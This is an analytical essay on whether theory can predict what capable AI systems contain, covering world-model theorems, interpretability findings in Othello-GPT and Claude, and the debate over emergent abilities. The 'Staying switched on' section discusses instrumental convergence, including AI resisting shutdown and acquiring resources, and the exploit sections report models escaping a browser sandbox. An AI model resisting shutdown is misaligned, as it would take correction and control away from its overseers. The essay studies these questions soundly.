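The perceptron also led to a necessity claim that is certainly true. In its simplest form it multiplies two inputs, each 0 or 1, by adjustable weights and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one input is 1. Then the weights must satisfy

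$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The middle two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one. A network of such units needs at least one layer between input and output to compute this function.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved many limits on what single-layer perceptrons can compute, and none of the later successes of neural networks contradicts them. They also judged, by intuition and without proof, that extending the perceptron to several layers would be sterile. Nearly every system that has since recognised faces or translated text well is a network with many layers.

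## Can theory say what any capable system must have?

Minsky and Papert's proof about single-layer perceptrons applies only to machines built that way. Other theorists have started from the task and tried to derive what any machine must have to perform it, whatever its design.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, and the system it regulates, such as the aircraft. The system's state S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is optimal, on their definition, when the outcome varies as little as possible, which means that its entropy is at a minimum:

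$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log p(z)$$

They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B.
2. Shift a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. The outcomes become more unequal, so the entropy falls.
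3. The regulator was therefore not optimal. In any given state, all the actions of an optimal regulator must lead to the same outcome.
4. The regulator can then drop all but one of those actions at no cost, which makes it simpler.

Conant and Ashby call this fixed mapping from states to actions a model of the system. They conclude that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

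The proof works, but its notion of a model is very weak. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator on this green. Its angle is also a constant function of the hole's position, so it counts as a model of where the hole is. The entropy measure has a similar weakness, since a player who always misses has an outcome as constant as one who never misses.

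*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator never has to work the state out. Much useful control is also less than optimal. A room thermostat reacts to the room's temperature and needs no information about the weather, which is why a commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says the theorem does not apply to it. This kind of control is good enough for most people, though Conant and Ashby accept that it is never perfect, because the temperature has to fall before the heating comes on.

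*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* presents a newer version of the theorem that covers more cases by treating a model as something an observer attributes to a system. Under this definition, every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial.

Wentworth's repair is more useful to a designer. He supposes that information arrives in two batches, that the regulator has limited room to store the first, and that the second determines which of many problems it has to solve. A student who can take one small card of notes into an exam without knowing the questions is in a similar position. If the range of possible questions is wide enough, an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must store exactly what the first batch X implies about the system S, which is the probability distribution P(S | X). This distribution can fairly be called a model, and the combination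 of limited memory and varied tasks forces the regulator to have it.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Two results from Google DeepMind also show that an agent able to handle enough variety must have a model of the world. The first, which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024, concerns agents that keep performing well when their surroundings change. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision affects only its own payoff, as when someone bets on a race, and that outsiders can change the things that determine the result. If the agent still decides optimally under a large enough set of these interventions, its decisions contain enough information to work out the true causal model of the situation, meaning which things influence which and how strongly. An agent that is only close to optimal must have an approximate model. An observer can recover the model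 by mixing two interventions in varying proportions and noting the proportion at which the agent's decision changes.

The second result concerns agents that can pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. In 1991 Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because a robot can keep looking at the world itself. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to show that sufficiently general agents do need a world model, which they define as an estimate of the chance that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. This definition is narrower than common usage. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term also covers video generators and learned simulators.

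They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, and always sees which state it is in.
- The agent accepts goals of up to *n* steps in order, possibly with alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it". It does not choose at random.
- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. δ is its failure rate.

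Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a true probability of one half, a failure rate of 10% and goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value. With 10,001 steps, it is within about 0.0075. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must contain an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. The bound is much looser for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, the bound at 101 steps allows an error nearly five times the true probability, so a competent agent may contain no information about a rare accident.

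The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and the robot must try the door ten times. Its goal is "open it at most *r* times, or open it more than *r* times", and its first action commits it to one of the two. When *r* is 2, a good agent bets on "more than 2". As *r* rises, "at most *r*" eventually becomes the better bet, in this case at 7. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch at 7 can infer that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries, the range shrinks to between about 0.69 and 0.70. An agent that makes mistakes may switch a little early or late, so the bound depends on its failure rate.

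The result doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin over every bet would fail at most half the time, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The agent may also be unable to see the true state. Cifuentes notes that this second extension is odd, because after its first action an optimal agent can move at random, so it only needs to calculate which bet is better. He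 adds that the result may fail if the agent has to hurry, and that it does fail if the goals are defined only by things the agent can observe.

This makes the conclusion seem less surprising, since an agent that bets well on every transition obviously has information about the odds. The result still matters because the agent doesn't have to have learned to state predictions, and because testers can measure competence more easily than they can inspect a network. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

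The theorem applies to a commercial model only if the model is reliable over long goals of the right kind, in an environment whose states and probabilities somebody could write down. Nobody has shown this for an assistant doing office work. The two DeepMind results also differ in the knowledge they require of an agent. An agent with new goals in a familiar factory may need to know only that a dial and a boiler's pressure rise together. If someone jams the dial, the agent also needs to know that the pressure moves the dial and not the reverse.

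### Many motives, little time

Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, argued that a system with limited resources needs something like emotion. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained that computer programs, unlike people, pursue one goal at a time and have no feelings. In a 1967 paper, Simon replied that any system that handles its goals one after another needs two kinds of control. It must be able to stop working on a goal when the result is good enough or when it has made no progress. It also needs an interrupt so that it can respond to something urgent, as an animal must stop eating when a predator approaches. Simon identified emotion largely with this interrupting mechanism.

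Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher went further in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981). They thought that a robot with several motives and limited powers, acting in a partly unpredictable world, would need ways to create, compare and suspend motives. Emotional states would arise as these motives disturbed one another, so no engineer would have to add an emotion module.

The first half of the argument is persuasive. A system that can do only one thing at a time in a changing world needs a way to change its priorities. But computers have had interrupts since the 1950s, and nobody considers those emotions. Sloman and Croucher would require much more, including motives that persist and repeatedly disturb other work. Whether a machine needs these additional features depends on how severe its limits are. A company that can afford a second copy of a system to watch for trouble has less need to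 let the first be distracted. The argument also concerns what emotions do, so it leaves open whether such a robot would feel anything.

### Staying switched on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its builders were careful, a chess-playing robot would try to gain resources, protect its goals from change and resist being turned off, since it could not win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a few intermediate aims, such as survival, resources and self-improvement, are useful for almost any final goal. If so, designers could predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

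Chess programs have been superhuman for decades and have never resisted being shut down. They choose only among moves on the board, and no move affects whether the program keeps running. The argument therefore applies only to a system that represents its own off switch, has goals about the wider world and can act on both. Drexler objects that many systems are not goal-seeking agents in this sense and that not every goal produces aims such as self-preservation. For example, a system asked to find a flight that lands before noon gains little by staying on after it has found one.

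The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were drawn at random, and found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that leave more choices open later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

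A simple case shows how the bias towards open choices arises. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent pick later among *m* others. If it values all *m* + 1 independently and at random, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it does best by staying on is

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

That is 50% with one alternative, 75% with three and 99.9% with 999. So the bias can be large when survival opens up many options, which seems to help Bostrom more than Gallow's summary suggests. However, *m* depends on how finely one divides up the future, and nobody draws an AI system's desires at random. Developers try to train for particular behaviour, and training could strengthen the bias or remove it. Gallow's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that almost any goal leads to a struggle for survival and resources. There is still reason to test for such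 behaviour in systems that plan, act in the world and have information about their own shutdown.

### Services or agents

People disagreed about whether developers would build such systems at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that they could build tools that only give advice. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents, which act on their own, would outcompete these tools because they would be faster and cheaper without a person approving each step. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, since a system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn and solve problems better than one that can't.

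Drexler's 2019 report, by contrast, treated agents as one class of product among many. He saw no need for them to drive progress, since research and development can supply new services. He thought developers would best build broad abilities by combining narrower ones, and he wrote in a section heading that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value".

By 2026, Gwern's commercial argument had held up better than Drexler's. The leading companies sell systems that browse, write and run programs, and work for long stretches without approval, because customers want the finished job. Reasoning models also fit his point about choosing one's own computation, since they can pursue a line of argument, check it and abandon it. A single general model now translates, programs and does much else, which counts against Drexler's expectation about narrow components. Drexler was closer on how companies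 use these systems. They typically start an agent for a particular job and discard it afterwards, and improvement still comes mainly from the company's research and its next training run, rather than from a single agent rewriting itself.

Drexler's claim that services would *suffice* has not been refuted, because the popularity of agents shows that people prefer them, not that the work requires them. Gwern predicted what competition would produce, so he did not need to claim that agents were necessary. His prediction was more useful to a designer deciding what to prepare for.

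### A board that nobody programmed

Trained networks have developed some of the features that theorists derived, or something like them, without anyone designing them in. The clearest example is from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists of moves from some 20 million randomly generated legal games. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. After training, about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was an illegal move.

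To test whether the network represented the board internally, the team fitted probes to its internal activity. The best probes got under 2% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network. The team then altered the activity so that a probe would read a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have reached it, so the network uses what the probe detects.

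Li's team needed fairly complex probes because they were looking for black and white discs. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that much simpler probes work if they are used to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A designer could reasonably have predicted that the network would represent the board, but could easily have been wrong about how it would represent the discs.

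Good predictions don't always come with a sound model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network on taxi routes through New York. It almost always suggested a legal next turn, but the street map they reconstructed from its output contained roads that don't exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about two thirds. We would expect this from the theorem about agents that look only one step ahead, since choosing a legal next turn requires much less knowledge of a city than crossing it when roads are closed. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want evidence of new, compact internal representations as well as success at a task before anyone calls an ability emergent. Othello-GPT comes closer to meeting that standard than the taxi network does.

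### A workspace in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied much larger models, Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for something with the same function as the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the human brain run in parallel, mostly out of awareness. A small part of what they produce enters the workspace, where other processes can use it for speech, planning and reasoning.

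They needed a way to find contents that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. A language model processes text in layers, and at each position in the text a list of numbers, *h*, passes from layer to layer. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* at layer ℓ would shift the same kind of list at the final layer, for the current position and all later ones. Then they averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

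$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying *h* by this matrix and then applying the model's usual last step for scoring words gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say at some point. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens. The averaging filters out links to a word that exist in only one context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five under instructions to "introspect deeply", the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". It also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

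The model used contents found in this way in reasoning as well as in speech. It could also hold a concept in the workspace on instruction while it did something else. When the researchers suppressed these contents, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but did worse at more complex reasoning. Only a few such concepts were strongly active at a time, and most of what the model represented lay outside the workspace. The directions for these concepts also connected more widely to the rest of the model than ordinary directions did, as one would expect of a format that many processes read and write.

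Some contents looked emotional, including "panic" during certain safety tests. This is weak support for Simon's view, because a model trained on human writing could have learned panic from that text without needing an interrupt.

The researchers say that the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, that its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and that they consider it an incomplete approximation. Because the lens looks for words, it will find a workspace full of words and would miss contents the model uses widely but cannot express. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though it invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the theory behind the work, Dehaene and Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds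 of questions with one of the researchers while the study was still changing, partly in response to those questions. That probably improved the study, but it makes their commentary less independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work neither shows nor rules out subjective experience.

### The same function in different machinery

Nobody had proved that a language model must have a workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues say it was not obvious that one would develop. According to the theory, the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel in loops and on competition between separate processors. Claude's network has no such loops within a single pass through its layers and no clearly separate processors. It seems to get a similar result in another way, much as crows and apes do with differently built brains. The functional argument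 for a workspace is that writing an intermediate result once, in a form that many processes can read, saves work. A theorist could have made that argument in advance and been roughly right about the function, but could not have used it to predict the workspace's layers, format or contents.

The theorems also leave open how an agent stores and uses information. Three robots could make identical bets about the sticky door. One might store the number 0.7, another might keep a record of past attempts and count them when asked, and a third might have a huge table with an answer to every possible bet. All three satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem establishes that the information is present in the agent's choices, but doesn't establish how the agent uses it. So the theorem doesn't require a separate world-model module of the kind LeCun proposed.

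Limited resources rule out some of these designs. In the 20-state environment, with five actions, there are 100 combinations of state and action at each step and up to 10^20 possible histories of ten steps, far too many for a table. Any system that performs well there must compress its history, as Wentworth's student must with the card. But there are many ways to compress, and an engineer who wants to correct one wrong belief in the robot has to know which one it uses. The engineer can correct the first robot by changing a number, whereas the second robot's false belief is spread over hundreds of remembered attempts.

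## Do new abilities appear without warning, or are they badly measured?

Developers have mostly found out what a new model can do by training it and testing it. A theorem about what any capable agent must contain doesn't predict what next year's model will be able to do. In 2026 two leading companies described abilities that had appeared as by-products of general progress. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such abilities arrive suddenly or only seem to because of how people score them.

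### Two cases from 2026

Jakub Pachocki's loss figures, from an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematical problems. Strong results in mathematics and cybersecurity came once the loss was below 0.8.

OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model at 0.76, solutions came one after another in a single Slack thread, which Pachocki found "deeply surreal". He thinks a similar change could happen in AI research as soon as 2027. He admits that OpenAI may not yet be testing for the unknown abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70.

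Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That seems right, but Mowshowitz also points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models still became much more capable through post-training and reasoning, so loss alone doesn't determine what a model can do. With the post-training methods of 2023, a base model with a loss of 0.76 might not have solved any open problems.

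The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact of measurement. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the published figures account for the change. If a new tokenizer split the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as before would have an 11% higher loss per token, because the same total loss would be divided among fewer tokens. A loss of 0.91, for example, would become 1.01. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

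Some of the data is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor for OpenAI's dataset were 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor were 0.3, the same fall would remove only 15%. It is therefore hard to say how large an improvement Pachocki is describing.

The second company, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The word "explicitly" matters because Anthropic did train the model to program,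 and someone who can repair a flaw in a program already understands much of what it takes to exploit it.

An exploit is code or data that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway to another 29.

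In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the remark described only the older model and was not a forecast that failed within a month.

Anthropic had some warning of Mythos Preview's cybersecurity ability, though it foresaw the kind of ability better than its size or when it would appear. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable in general, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a new model widely. It already had a set of cybersecurity tests, so it knew what kind of ability to look for. It was less prepared for the size of the change. Mythos Preview got nearly full marks on most of those tests, so the team had to have it look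 for unknown flaws in real software.

### Abilities missing from smaller models

Much of the dispute goes back to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In a typical case, the score stays at the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs well above it. Their examples include the following, with size measured in parameters, the adjustable connection strengths of a network:

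| Ability | Model that showed it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| doing better on maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| answering MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

In the last example, GPT-3's developers guessed wrong about what a machine needs. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word test, even at its largest size. The developers suspected its design or its training objective, and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test without that change, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

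The model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM may have had better training data. Researchers first found that training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got the same behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

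Wei and colleagues conclude that emergent abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. This is true for a forecaster who has only flat scores to go on, but it doesn't follow if something else about the small models was changing with size. Wei and colleagues found such a change in six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Small models scored near chance on all six, but the probability they gave to the correct answer was already rising with size. Wei and colleagues said that this didn't explain the jumps in score or let them predict where the jumps would come.

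### The arithmetic of ten steps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that observation into an objection. Suppose an answer takes *L* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the scorer gives credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent,

$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

For ten steps, this gives:

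| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

As a model improves steadily from 0.8 to 0.99, its success rate rises from just over 10% to about 90%. A small test makes the change look even sharper. The model in the first row gets about one whole answer in a thousand right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a reader will conclude that it lacks the ability.

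Three-digit addition shows how much the scoring method can explain. Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If we assume that a model is equally likely to get each of the three digits right, independently of the others, its accuracy per digit is the cube root of its score, which gives 22%, 43% and 93%. The first two models differ in size by about one doubling and the last two by nearly four. Accuracy on whole answers therefore rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling and then 19, which looks like a sudden acceleration. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then 13, so its improvement slowed.

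Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by giving GPT-3 models of different sizes two arithmetic tasks. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the sudden jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of the 39 scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first.

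They also made an ability seem to emerge by changing how they measured it. They trained networks of increasing size to reproduce small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs reproduced with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Chance could also explain some of the claims. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about ten families of models. With so many combinations, a few will show a jump by luck. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but those figures multiply to only 88,000, which is still enough for the argument to hold.

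The objection is more useful for explaining why a score jumps than for predicting the jump. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is false. A model that gets 80% of steps right could get 80% of whole answers right if its mistakes all fall in the same few answers, or none right if every answer contains a mistake. The smooth curve for single steps is consistent with either result. At 99% per step, the range narrows to between 90% and 99% of whole answers, but by then the model already has the ability.

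Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, but they don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities. The wider question is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, presents both the original claim and the objection.

### Scores that stay flat on a finer scale

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. Many of their examples are multiple-choice tests, which have no series of steps whose probabilities multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that ordinary scoring hides progress on these tests too, because the probability a model gives the right option can rise for a long time before it overtakes the others. Researchers can check this by looking at the probabilities directly.

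Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, did so. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data, and gave them 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. (This value isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures, because the data and the tokenizer differ.)

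Two of those four tests, MMLU and a Chinese exam called C-Eval, are multiple-choice. The team rescored them by the probability the model gave to the right option, and this measure also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

A second measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. For one question it is

$$\sum_{j} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

where *ŷⱼ* is the probability the model gives to option *j*, *yⱼ* is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and a lower score is better. Du and colleagues warn that a falling Brier score doesn't always mean that a model has got better at the task, and a simple case shows why. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that knows just as little but gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Its score is half as high, and it hasn't learned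 a single answer.

In one analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump, switched to the Brier score, and found smooth improvement instead. Some of that improvement may have come from models becoming less overconfident, which weakens the result.

Du and colleagues provide good evidence that scoring doesn't cause every flat line, though they rely on few tests. They ran the finer check only on the two exams. The other two tests with a threshold use the same maths word problems, one in English and the other in Chinese translation, and give credit only for the correct final answer.

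A threshold in loss is also somewhat useful for forecasting. Once one model has passed it, forecasters can use a scaling law to estimate when another model trained on the same data will reach it. They can't do this before any model has passed the threshold, which is why Du and colleagues still say that some abilities can't be predicted from models with higher loss.

According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took the original claim about emergence as evidence against forecasting in general, but later work has been more encouraging. In one project, researchers compared 25 training datasets using very small models and graded measures of the probability each model assigned to the right answer. With a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the full-sized models, they could predict which dataset would give better results on MMLU and several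 other benchmarks more than 80% of the time. Graded measures can therefore pick up a signal very early, although predicting which dataset is better is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

### A sudden change inside the network

All this evidence is about a model's outputs. Researchers have also watched an ability form inside networks during training.

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built from layers that contain attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens in the text to later ones. Some heads let a model continue a pattern it has already met in the same text. Suppose a story mentions a Tomasz Zielinski, whom the model has never come across in training. The next time "Tomasz" appears, two heads working together make "Zielinski" a likely continuation:

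1. A head in one layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Zielinski" now carries the information that it followed "Tomasz".
2. At the second "Tomasz", a head in a later layer finds the token that carries this record and raises the probability of that token coming next.

The second of these is called an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, so it is a general rule rather than a memorised list. A network with only one layer can't form an induction head this way, because the second step needs the result of the first.

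*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period early in training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text in a passage, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. When they changed the network's design so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of the improvement disappeared.

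Smaller experiments support this. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a network that had to label items using examples in its prompt. At first it learned only to pick at random between the two labels in the prompt. Then its loss dropped abruptly as induction heads formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks 19 quantities that together describe a very simple network. Only three grew large, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers kept only these three, the head still formed, and did so slightly faster.

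A scoring method can't explain these jumps, because they appear in the loss itself, which reflects even small improvements. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss changes smoothly as models get larger. Induction heads don't contradict that assumption, because they form during the training of a single model, whether small or large. They show that training can change a network abruptly, but not that making a model larger gives it abilities that smaller ones lack. For large models, Olsson and colleagues also have only correlational evidence linking induction heads to most of the improvement.

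*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that does depend on size. A transformer can't solve it without a minimum number of layers, and harder versions need more. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the idea that emergence is a mirage. The argument is strong for that task, much as Minsky and Papert's proof was for single-layer perceptrons. But nobody has shown that exam questions or exploits have a limit of this kind, and a model that writes out its intermediate steps can do more steps in a row than it has layers.

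### Who needs nine-tenths of an answer?

Partial credit helps a researcher track progress, but it often doesn't help the person using the answer. A ten-digit phone number with nine correct digits is the wrong number. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but rises smoothly under a finer measure. The jump matters to a designer worried about consequences. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want.

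Exploits are a good example, because a mostly finished exploit is usually useless to an attacker. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a new benchmark that gives partial credit. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages, and divides the work of exploiting them into 16 abilities on five levels. These range from reaching or triggering the flaw to being able to run any code, which amounts to taking over a browser tab.

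Every model could trigger the flaws. Starting with Opus 4.6, models also gained some control inside the sandbox, a barrier that V8 puts around a web page's data. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of the sandbox, and it completed the whole exploit for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model completed an exploit with the standard software, though one completed two with its developer's own tools. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's authors checked the results.

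With hindsight, partial credit on ExploitBench seems to show the danger coming, since Opus 4.6 had already started on the level just below, but the benchmark appeared only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Before that, Anthropic had its own test, which graded the crashes a model could cause in about a thousand open-source projects from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview then reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten targets. A forecaster who had only the two earlier models' results would have had little reason to expect that. Partial credit therefore gives a warning only if the scale measures the steps on which models are about to improve.

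Pass-or-fail tests also give some warning if they are large enough. ExploitGym, another new benchmark, tests whether models can exploit 898 flaws. Within the two-hour limit, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them in the intended way and Mythos Preview exploited 157. On a test with only 20 flaws, Opus 4.6 would probably have scored zero, and the same tenfold improvement would have looked like a new ability appearing without warning.

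### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides have missed what scientists usually mean by emergence, which doesn't require a jump. A glass of water contains an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer can predict how the water will flow from a few quantities such as pressure and density. Those quantities are emergent because they give a much shorter description that still predicts what happens.

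A sudden jump in performance isn't enough to show that an ability has emerged. A program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its last piece, and then work perfectly, but nobody would say that its abilities had emerged. Similarly, a neural network could fail a test until it learns the last fact or trick it needs.

Krakauer and colleagues therefore look for changes inside the model. They list five signs, and expect at least some of them to be present:

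- a new organisation that arises as the system grows and allows a simpler description
- an abrupt transition to such an organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system itself uses
- a new set of basic elements for encoding what it has learned
- success on tasks unlike those it learned from

They hold trained systems to a stricter standard than water. The molecules in water are simple and all alike, so any complicated behaviour comes from their interaction. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a vast amount of human knowledge, and the training adjusts each of its connections individually. The more of the world people have described in text, the less surprising it is that a model trained on that text can do something its developers haven't seen before.

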